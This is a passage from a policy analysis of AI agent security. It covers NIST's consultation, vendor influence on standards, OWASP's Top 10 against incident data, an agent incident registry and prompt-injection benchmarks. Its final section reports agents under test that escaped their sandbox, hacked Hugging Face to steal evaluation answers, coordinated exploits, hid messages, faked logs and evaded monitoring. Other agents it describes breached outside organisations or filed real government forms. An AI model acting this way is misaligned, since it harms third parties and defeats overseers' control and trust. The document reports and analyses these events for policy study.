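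- attacks on a model during training or use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions are in something the agent reads
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
- harmful behavior by models that nobody has compromised

The third type is failure without an adversary. NIST's examples are specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. The behavior counts only if it threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. Deleting a database counts because it threatens availability. NIST also asked about the use of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions, a question relevant to Replit's July 2025 incident.

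NIST had therefore included accidents before any vendor responded to its notice. All seven of the notice's footnotes cite NIST's own work rather than OWASP, MITRE or a company. But the notice isn't free of vendor influence, because one of the cited documents is the 2025 attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, two of whom worked for Cisco. Once NIST has published a category, later writers can cite NIST without mentioning the company that helped write it.

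The questions lean toward security. NIST invited responses from agent developers, deployers and computer security researchers in particular, and asked which "cybersecurity guidelines, frameworks, and best practices" were most relevant. Near the end, it asked whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity could contribute, but that question wasn't among the nine it asked respondents with limited time to answer first.

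### Who answered, and what they wanted

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, found over 80 substantive comments in the docket. They give links to the filings of 71 organizations, counting each organization once. Grouped by type, these are:

| Type of organization | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 39 | OpenAI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nielsen |
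| Trade associations and industry forums | 12 | BSA, USTelecom, Frontier Model Forum |
| Universities and their research centers | 5 | Princeton, MIT, CSET |
| Think tanks | 3 | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Public agencies | 1 | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Other or unclear | 11 | OpenID Foundation, Partnership on AI |

Companies and their associations account for 51 of the 71, or 72%. Some assignments are debatable, and the list is missing some entries, such as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026), which cited research on models that resist being shut down. But any reasonable grouping would show a large industry majority. Only a minority of these companies are mainly security vendors. Many build agents, and others, such as JPMorgan Chase, also have reason to care about using them safely.

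Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing documents to agents instead of building a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft asked for this, and so did CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Respondents mostly cited NIST's own frameworks, along with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's two Top 10 lists and an international standard for managing AI. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed extending ATLAS and setting up a database like CVE for AI vulnerabilities.

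Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection the consensus choice for the most serious threat. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argued that a model can't be trusted to refuse malicious instructions by itself, so at least one fixed control should operate outside the model. Some of them sell security products, but the best evidence for the claim came from the Foundation for American Innovation and CSET, which don't. They supplied studies in which attackers who adapted to a model's defenses got past them more than 90% of the time.

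Companies often recommended remedies close to what they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Elastic, which sells monitoring tools, described a security operations center that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and reverses their actions. The coding-agent company Cognition wanted agents to run in virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on the same computer share the core of its operating system.

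None of this was secret, and some of it is probably right. Cognition's argument about containers is technical, and any engineer can check it. The OpenID Foundation, which wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), is a nonprofit that maintains the standards many websites use for logging in. Its members know a great deal about identity and would probably see identity problems in agents whether or not anyone stood to profit.

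Respondents with no product to promote sometimes wanted quite different things. Researchers at Princeton asked for ways to measure agents' reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would fail about 100 times a day at 99.9% and once a day at 99.999%. Reliability in this sense covers every failure, whether or not an attacker is involved.

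Organizations that focus on accidents aren't necessarily neutral either. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called NIST's focus on security "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through its behavior. It proposed making "behavioral safety" a separate domain. The argument is good, but The Box Commons was also building a credential system for that domain.

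The agent developers' filings are also some evidence against the expectation that developers will try to keep their failures out of official definitions. Anthropic (2026) called NIST's questions urgent. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, both Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal information security law and NIST's guide to handling incidents don't fit cases in which an authorized agent causes harm. A developer that wanted to keep such accidents out of official definitions could have said nothing, since the existing definitions already fitted them badly. But a developer that helps write a new definition can also influence how narrow it is.

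### What NIST did next

In May 2026 NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. The second finding deserves some caution because NIST had stated in its request that security problems could stymie adoption, and then asked respondents to what extent they did. Companies that sell security also had an incentive to agree.

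Several of NIST's later projects match requests in the docket, but each has another plausible origin.

| Request in the docket | What NIST did | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own verifiable identities | Began a series of posts on agent identity | NIST already published guidelines on digital identity |
| Update definitions of an incident | Listed its incident guide for revision | A 2025 White House plan had already prompted the work |
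| Extend existing documents to agents | Added an index of attacks on agents to its taxonomy | NIST had already revised the taxonomy several times |

The identity series is the case to watch. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), its second post, was published in October. Identity vendors had asked NIST to address this subject, but choosing a subject favors them much less than choosing a design would.

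The incident work began in May with a workshop that drew more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in place of AI.) The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a kind of incident that involves no attacker.

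On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition of its attack taxonomy, with comments due by December 18. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco is no longer an author, and Alie Fordyce has moved from Cisco to ElevenLabs, a company known for AI voices. The draft by Vassilev and colleagues therefore has no author at a company whose main business includes selling AI security. It still covers only attacks, organized by what attackers want, know and can do, and its new material is about attacks on agents. If Cisco's staff had been the reason for that limited scope, one might expect the new edition to be broader.

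This counts against the idea that vendors were responsible for leaving accidents out, and fits with NIST and MITRE having chosen the same limit in 2019. It isn't conclusive, because all five authors also worked on the previous edition and people rarely rebuild a scheme they already have. It also doesn't show whether vendors influenced the remedies.

The docket's influence on the draft is hard to establish. In its announcement, NIST (2026) credits a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but doesn't mention the request for information. However, Maia Hamin of NIST is an author of both the draft and the summary of responses, so at least one person working on the taxonomy knew the filings well. Comparing the agent attacks in the draft with those in the filings and in earlier academic papers could settle the question.

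NIST seems to have split its three types of failure between two lines of work, with attacks going into the taxonomy and accidents into the incident guidance. A tester can turn a named attack into a test before anyone gets hurt, while an incident definition is mostly used afterward.

### Advice and duties

Most of these documents aren't binding. The more binding a document is, the weaker the evidence tends to be that vendor-influenced lists shaped it.

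| Official text | Possible source | Evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's guide | The British guide, which cites OWASP | Copied wording | Advice |
| The British guide | OWASP's lists | Citations and a shared author | Advice on a voluntary code |
| NIST's 2026 draft taxonomy | Earlier editions co-written by vendor staff | Shared authors | Advice |
| NIST's posts on agent identity | Identity vendors' filings | Consultation responses | Advice |
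| Section 1512 | Protect AI's submission | Resemblance | A duty on the Secretary of Defense |

Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that companies that want customers and insurance may have little choice but to comply with a "voluntary" NIST standard. A court deciding whether a company was negligent may compare its conduct with the standard. Federal buyers can put the standard into their contracts, and insurers can use it to decide whom to cover. The payment card industry made the OWASP Top 10 hard to avoid in the 2000s, and Senator Warner's bill would do something similar with NIST's attack taxonomy.

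Advice becomes binding in this way only if someone else adopts it, and the effect depends on which part they adopt. The British guide states that companies can meet the code in ways other than those in its examples, but an insurer in a hurry might adopt the examples and leave out that statement.

### Seats on committees and the risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the industry they govern at the public's expense. Industry's presence on standards committees is easy to count. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members it identified on JTC 21, Europe's main AI standards committee, came from companies or consultancies. JTC 21 writes standards to support the EU AI Act and is separate from the ETSI committee that adopted the British guide. Industry's share of the American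 docket was even larger, but anyone could file there, and commenters do not get a vote.

Companies can hold a majority of seats on a committee without capturing it, because they often want opposite things, and on JTC 21 national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The seat count still matters because it shows who has the time and money to attend, and much of the work on a standard is drafting, which only those present can do.

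For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture would come about. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. A failure taxonomy is well suited to agenda-setting, since officials find it easier to act on a problem with a name. But the interviews recorded experts' concerns, so they can't establish how often these practices occur or whether security taxonomies are a common means of capture.

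Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that capture is currently a major problem for agent security. The companies that answered NIST make models, identity systems, cloud platforms, monitoring tools and isolation software, and no single group is strong enough to dictate the result. They see more danger in the choice of a technical standard. If NIST based its guidance on one company's identity design, every other firm would have to build around it, giving that company a lasting advantage. Only one respondent, the app developers' trade group ACT, directly raised the effect on competition. It feared that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind would shut out small developers.

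The argument about fragmentation works well for contests between vendors but less well where they agree. Identity, monitoring and isolation firms compete for the same budgets, yet all of them gain if official guidance says that an agent needs several layers of purchased protection. They have little reason to point out that a confirmation step before deletion would prevent many accidents for free, although ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all wanted people to approve the most consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint.

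Officials would write worse categories without these companies' help. Developers have the logs that show how agents fail, and security firms see attacks across many customers. Without them, an agency would have to rely on published papers and news reports, which are incomplete. NIST also has a legal mandate to help industry improve its products, so consulting companies is part of its job.

To be useful, a vendor's claim should still be convincing when it comes from someone with nothing to sell. The claim that a model can't reliably refuse malicious instructions came from vendors, but a think tank could make it as well, and the published attacks support it. The claim that agents need verifiable identities also passes this test fairly easily. The claim that those identities must be tied to internet domain names might turn out to be correct, but NIST should want someone other than a seller of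 domain names to make the case.

The wording of a requirement matters as much as its source. If official guidance required that an agent be unable to destroy customer data permanently without a person's approval, a developer could comply with a confirmation prompt, restricted permissions or a purchased control, and an auditor could test the result. If the guidance instead required a "runtime protection platform", only the purchased control would comply, and a company could have one and still lose customer data. The card industry's current rule on web applications is closer to requiring a product than an outcome.

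Officials could also explain which suggestions they accepted and why. The NIST docket is already public, as OWASP's draft was in 2017, and NIST promised to post every relevant comment without redaction. When NIST publishes firmer guidance on agent identity, anyone will be able to compare it with the filings from Okta, GoDaddy and others and look for borrowed designs.

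## August and September 2026: expert rankings compared with incident records

Under British guidance, some companies should train their staff on OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, so it matters whether its ranking matches what goes wrong in practice. In August 2026 OWASP compared its experts' ranking with incident records for the first time. A month later, researchers at a company that sells agent security described a registry of agent failures that separates accidents from attacks and real harm from demonstrations. Both groups' figures come closer to a test of vendor bias than a count of committee seats does, although neither group set out to test for it.

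### A vote checked against 6,639 incidents

Earlier editions of the language-model list relied only on the judgment of the hundreds of practitioners who contribute to it. For the edition that OWASP (2026) released in early August, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

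| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 |

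Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency ranked similarly in the vote and by incidents, but two other entries ranked very differently. Voters put Prompt Injection first, while a ranking by incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, which covers false output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from Invicti, which sells security testing for web applications, gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a nonexistent critical flaw reported by a coding assistant.

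Vendor bias could produce this pattern, since security firms sell protection against prompt injection, while a false answer needs no attacker and is harder to present as a security problem. Professional habit could also produce it. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by Mend.io, another security firm, argues that practitioners are "calibrated to attacker-driven risk". It also claims that the most expensive failures in the record had no attacker. The incident ranking doesn't support that claim, because it counts incidents and not their cost. Many minor errors can do less harm than one serious break-in, so voters who were thinking of the worst outcomes could disagree with the count without being wrong.

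Voters also supported some categories that need no attacker. Excessive Agency, which covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than they need, rose three places, supported by both the vote and the incident records. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, mainly because of the vote, according to Mend.io. An attacker can run up a company's computing bill, but so can an agent stuck in a loop, as Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs. Voters were evidently willing to rank such problems highly, so a general tendency to overlook accidents can't fully explain their low opinion of Misinformation.

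OWASP's leaders gave the incidents a low weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the voters. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the choice of weight can decide the order. The table below illustrates this with ranks invented to fit the broad pattern. It assumes that OWASP averaged ranks, which may not be how it combined the votes and the incidents.

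| Entry | Vote rank | Incident rank | Average with 75% on the vote | Average with 50% on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Averaging the ranks with three-quarters of the weight on the vote would move Sensitive Information Disclosure ahead of Prompt Injection into first place, as would any weight above 10% on the incidents. With equal weights, Misinformation would also overtake Prompt Injection. Prompt Injection stayed first, so if these ranks are roughly right, OWASP must have done something other than average them. It might have combined vote totals in which Prompt Injection had a large lead, or made an allowance for that entry. ReversingLabs reports that the 75–25 balance decided every final rank. Invicti instead attributes Prompt Injection's first place mainly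 to what OWASP calls a "defense effect".

### Whether defenses explain the missing attacks

OWASP's argument is that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could be true. A bank with good locks may have no burglaries and still need the locks. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody records

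The number of recorded incidents alone can't show whether defenders are holding off an enormous threat or few attackers are trying. Suppose attackers make a million attempts, 0.1% succeed and somebody records a tenth of the successes. That gives 100 recorded incidents. Ten thousand attempts with a 10% success rate and the same rate of recording also give 100.

OWASP's choice of sources makes its explanation less convincing. Vulnerability databases list known flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so blocking attacks doesn't directly reduce the number of entries. Attention might even increase that number, because more researchers looking for prompt injection should find more ways to do it. OWASP also needs to explain why defenses would lower prompt injection's rank so much more than those of other risks. Companies spend heavily on preventing data leaks too, yet Sensitive Information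 Disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the record.

Invicti accepts the defense effect but describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defenses were the main reason for the low count, these routes should produce many incidents, unless attackers don't use them much yet. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. His account fits the defense effect only if the useful defenses are outside the model. For example, an attacker may fool an agent with tight permissions and gain nothing, and probably nobody will report it.

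Some of the missing cases may be filed under other headings. A prompt injection that leaks data is also a disclosure of sensitive information, and the CVE title for EchoLeak mentions only the disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers sorted such cases by outcome, they would have undercounted prompt injection regardless of how good the defenses were. Developers who decline to assign CVE numbers to these flaws would also reduce the count.

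Data on attempts would settle much of this. A group of companies could log every attempted prompt injection against their agents for a year, including the failures, and let an independent team remove false alarms and the companies' own tests. If OWASP is right, the team should find many attempts and few successes. Companies with weak defenses should see more successful attacks for the same number of attempts, and successes should fall when a company adds a defense, even if attempts don't. If the team found few attempts anywhere, the voters would probably be overrating the risk, at least for now. Firms that sell prompt injection filters must already have some of this data, but they have a reason to overcount attacks because they charge for blocking them, so outsiders would need the raw logs.

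Until somebody collects such data, the defense effect is too convenient an explanation, because no result could have counted against the voters' first choice. A high count would have confirmed that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP takes the low count as a sign that defenders are working hard.

### A record sorted into OWASP's own categories

The incident record is also biased. OWASP chose the databases, built the classifiers and sorted the incidents into its own categories. This process could reorder the list but was unlikely to reveal a missing entry. The project also set aside 1,075 incidents for lack of detail. If accident reports tend to be vaguer than security advisories, this would have removed a larger share of accidents than of attacks.

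The incident ranking also depends on the mix of sources. Vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws that an attacker could exploit, while databases of AI harms contain many false statements by chatbots. Adding more records of the second kind would raise Misinformation's rank even if models were wrong no more often. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm. He overstates what the incident data shows, since a record of a flaw doesn't show that it harmed anyone.

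Two security firms used different entries in the ranking to support advice that suited their own products, though the advice may be good. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity said Excessive Agency's third place "tells enterprises where to start" and recommended limiting what a fooled agent can reach, which is close to what Zenity sells. Mend.io emphasized Misinformation instead. It argued that the company whose model wrote some code shouldn't also check it, then listed its own checking tools.

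The project's leaders also have commercial ties. Wilson works for Exabeam, and his co-leader, Rock Lambros, was at Zenity in May. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. Among other remedies, Wilson recommends giving agents read-only tools and requiring a person to approve anything hard to reverse. Developers can do both without buying much. He also recommends putting software between the model and other systems to enforce a policy, which is easier for vendors to sell.

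Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected to the emphasis on limiting agents. He told ReversingLabs that an agent with fewer powers is less able to find and repair its own security gaps, and that the industry would respond to OWASP's advice by adding yet another control. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt to them. This approach works better for faults an agent can undo than for permanent deletions.

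OWASP deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed its voters and for letting it affect the ranking, where misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Leaders determined to favor attacks could have left out the incident records. However, the comparison covers only the language-model list, which treats a model as one component of an application. OWASP covers models that act on their own in a separate list for agents.

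### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects failures of agents specifically. All five researchers work for Anaconda, a software company. They disclose that the company sells agent-security products and that this is a conflict of interest affecting what they collected and how they classified it.

They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and an exact supporting quotation. They left out deepfakes, biased output and ordinary jailbreaks.

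For each record, the researchers noted how the event became public, whether the agent itself acted, and whether a real party suffered harm. They count Lemkin's deleted database as real data loss but EchoLeak only as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
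| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The table doesn't show that accidents are more dangerous than attacks. Researchers disclose a flaw so that the developer can fix it before anyone gets hurt, which makes realized harm rare in that row almost by definition. People seldom publicize an accident unless it did some damage, so the registry has few accidental near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database.

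The 92 no-adversary failures also include many that OWASP's agent list was never meant to cover. Subtracting the registry's group totals shows that 44 of them involved physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of those 44 did harm. Kumar and colleagues focus on a narrower group of 336 records, in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Only 38 of these were failures with no adversary, and 34 of those 38 did harm.

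For this narrower group, comparing accidents' share of published records with their share of the harm gives a rough version of the test for vendor bias.

| | Share of the 336 records | Share of the 81 records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild | 56 (17%) | 44 (54%) |
| Failures with no adversary | 38 (11%) | 34 (42%) |
| Disclosures and demonstrations | 242 (72%) | 3 (4%) |

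Ranking failures by the number of published records gives accidents about a quarter of the weight that counting harmful events would give them. The public literature on agent failures, at least in this registry's sample, therefore leans heavily toward attacks that hadn't hurt anyone when researchers described them.

Vendors are not the only cause, since the largest single source of records is embracethered.com, which the researchers describe as an independent research site. It contributed 75 of the 336 records in the narrower group, all of them flaws or demonstrations without realized harm. Leaving it out raises the share of records with harm from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). This supports the more innocent explanation that attacks are easier to document than accidents. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40% (67 of 166).

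The same problem could mislead a buyer who used the registry to judge how risky agents are. In the narrower group, 8% of the records about AI assistants involved realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents are attacks in the wild or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

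The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. One person made or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. In 113 records, it is debatable whether it was the AI that acted. The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble.

The missing information about safeguards is a bigger problem for the question of bias. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't reveal whether any safeguard worked. The registry therefore can't show how many accidents a free confirmation step would have prevented, or how many would have taken a product like those Anaconda sells to prevent.

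Kumar and colleagues also sorted the records by OWASP's Top 10 for agents. All 451 records within that list's scope fitted at least one category, and 350 fitted more than one. The list can evidently cover accidents, but this result is weaker evidence that it is complete, because the researchers wrote rules for matching records to categories and some categories are very broad. Under their rules, for example, the Rogue Agents category covers any agent that behaves harmfully outside its intended function.

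The registry may well be missing many accidents. Cyera had earlier counted 137 cases in which agents did real damage with no attacker, four times the 34 in the registry's narrower group. Part of the gap may come from the two firms' different rules for what to include, but it still shows how much the apparent importance of accidents depends on who is counting them.

### A benchmark with an attacker in every case

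Kumar and colleagues then used the registry to examine InjecAgent, a benchmark that Zhan, Liang and colleagues published in 2024. It tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the results that their tools return. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, so the total makes the benchmark look more varied than it is.

The registry divides agent systems into 12 types, and the researchers matched InjecAgent's tools to three of them. Enterprise assistants and browser agents have 434 cases each, and coding agents have 186. The other nine types, including systems in which several agents work together, have none, although matching the tools differently could change that number. More importantly, all 1,054 cases require an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a live database during a code freeze.

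This limits what a good score means, but it isn't a fault in the benchmark, which measures indirect prompt injection, as its full title states, and doesn't have to cover other dangers. A buyer or regulator would be wrong, though, to treat the score as a measure of whether an agent is safe. Kumar and colleagues note that two other well-known benchmarks also involve people with bad intentions. AgentDojo has 629 security cases in which someone attacks the agent, alongside 97 harmless tasks, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

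To test for accidents, the researchers suggest varying an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and its means of recovery, without adding any malicious text. For example, a tester might ask an agent to delete old files on a server where the live database is named like a test copy. Testers have to think up such cases themselves, because there is no catalog of accident techniques comparable to ATLAS.

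Anaconda could benefit from filling this gap, because members of the same team developed a method for generating tests of AI agents and already use the registry to supply it with scenarios. But anyone can check Anaconda's claim about InjecAgent without trusting the firm, by reading the cases and looking for one that has no attacker.

### How to test for vendor bias directly

Neither study isolates vendor bias, because neither compares people who have something to sell with similar people who don't. OWASP's ranking combines the votes of security vendors' staff with everyone else's, and the registry contains no expert votes. Both studies show a gap between what specialists discuss and what has caused recorded harm, but that gap could come from bias, expertise, foresight or poor records.

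A better study would compare voters with one another. Before OWASP's next vote, a university team could ask each voter for their employer, their job and the kinds of incident they have handled. Other researchers, who hadn't seen the votes, would work out which categories each employer's products address, using product pages saved before voting began. The team could then fit a simple model of the points that voter *i* gives to category *j*:

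Points(*i*, *j*) = Category(*j*) + *b* × Sells(*i*, *j*) + *c* × Experience(*i*, *j*) + error

Category(*j*) is the general level of concern about failure type *j*. Sells(*i*, *j*) is 1 if voter *i*'s employer sells a product that addresses that type of failure and 0 otherwise, and Experience(*i*, *j*) is the number of such failures the voter has dealt with. The main quantity is *b*, the extra points voters give to failures that their employers' products address. If *b* is close to zero, commercial interest has little effect on the vote.

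Suppose staff at firms that sell prompt injection filters give Prompt Injection nine points out of ten and Misinformation four. Security specialists with similar experience at universities, banks and insurers give them eight and five. The first group rates Prompt Injection five points higher than Misinformation and the second rates it three points higher, so the difference linked to having a product is two points. If both groups rated it five points higher, vendors' products wouldn't explain the high ranking, however few incidents anyone had recorded. Because both groups judge the same categories, the team doesn't need to know how dangerous prompt injection is or settle the argument about the defense effect.

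A positive *b* wouldn't prove bias, since people who worry about prompt injection may choose to work for firms that fight it. Company takeovers could help separate these explanations. When a large security firm buys a startup, as Check Point did with Lakera, the buyer's existing staff gain a commercial interest in a new category without any change in their training. If those who never worked on the new product began to rank its category higher, while similar people elsewhere did not, commercial interest would become a more likely explanation. The team would also need to ask whether these staff had learned something from their new colleagues that changed their rankings.

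Voters can only rank the categories they are given, but the OWASP dispute of 2017 was about an entry that two people had drafted. The study should therefore let voters propose their own categories and should follow the text through its dated drafts. The team could check whether contributors suggest remedies that their employers sell more often than others working on the same entry do. The study should also include agent developers, with the opposite prediction for failures of their own products.

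Such a study would be hard to run well. Colleagues tend to share opinions, so 50 voters from one company provide much less information than 50 from 50 different companies. Some people would refuse to take part if their employer could find out how they voted. The university could keep individual ballots private and publish results only for groups large enough to hide how each person voted. Voters who knew the study's purpose might also suppress their bias, which would improve the list but make the bias harder to measure.

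Psychiatry offers a partial precedent. In 2006 Lisa Cosgrove and colleagues published a study of 170 experts who had worked on the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which names and defines mental disorders. They found that 95 of the experts (56%) had financial ties to drug companies, including every member of the panels on mood disorders and schizophrenia. Drugs are a standard treatment for those conditions, so the ties were most common where drug companies had the most to gain, but also where they most needed expert help. The researchers didn't connect the ties to anyone's votes or to the wording of any diagnosis, so they couldn't show that the ties had changed the manual. Outsiders can already count similar ties among contributors to OWASP's lists, whose names are published, but they would need the ballots and drafts to learn whether the contributors' employers influenced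 the lists.

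## July to December 2026: agent break-ins and the legal definitions of an incident

By the summer of 2026, California and the European Union both required AI developers to report certain incidents. Unlike expert rankings, which help companies decide what to test, the legal definitions of an incident determined what developers had to report to the government. Then agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Officials had to work out whether their definitions covered the break-ins, and agent developers had a commercial interest in the outcome.

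### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The best-documented break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

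*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP, explains how the agents shared what they learned. They turned an internal tool for distributing code into a message board, where one agent could post a working exploit for the others to use. OpenAI reset the board and closed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's monitoring missed the scheme, which came to light about two months later when heavy model traffic caused an outage.

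A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software, which let the agents run their own code. They then gained wider access and moved through the company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed.

### From an attack to a mistake

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. It described an "end to end" attack by an autonomous agent, did not know whose agent it was, and had already told law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) then reported OpenAI's account that its models had "inadvertently" hacked the site. OpenAI didn't mean to attack anyone, but "inadvertently" is a poor description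 of the agents, which worked hard to get in.

OpenAI's description of the models' motive held up fairly well. It said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Hugging Face's technical report later supported this, and one of its writers, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the cloud system was in a mode that only simulates the result.

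OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. It let two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the case, and METR's report in late August described agents that left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far the security failures went or how well it had handled them. The public therefore knows much less about the company's conduct than about the agents'. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for smaller technology firms, said that almost everything known about the case came from the company responsible. That slightly understates the role of Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and published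 its own findings.

Other companies controlled when people learned of their agents' break-ins. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organizations.

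Some of the agents' actions involved no hacking. In one Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

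### What the laws require

Laws that require AI incident reports are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" developers, those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds:

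- **Stolen or altered weights:** somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Evaluations designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

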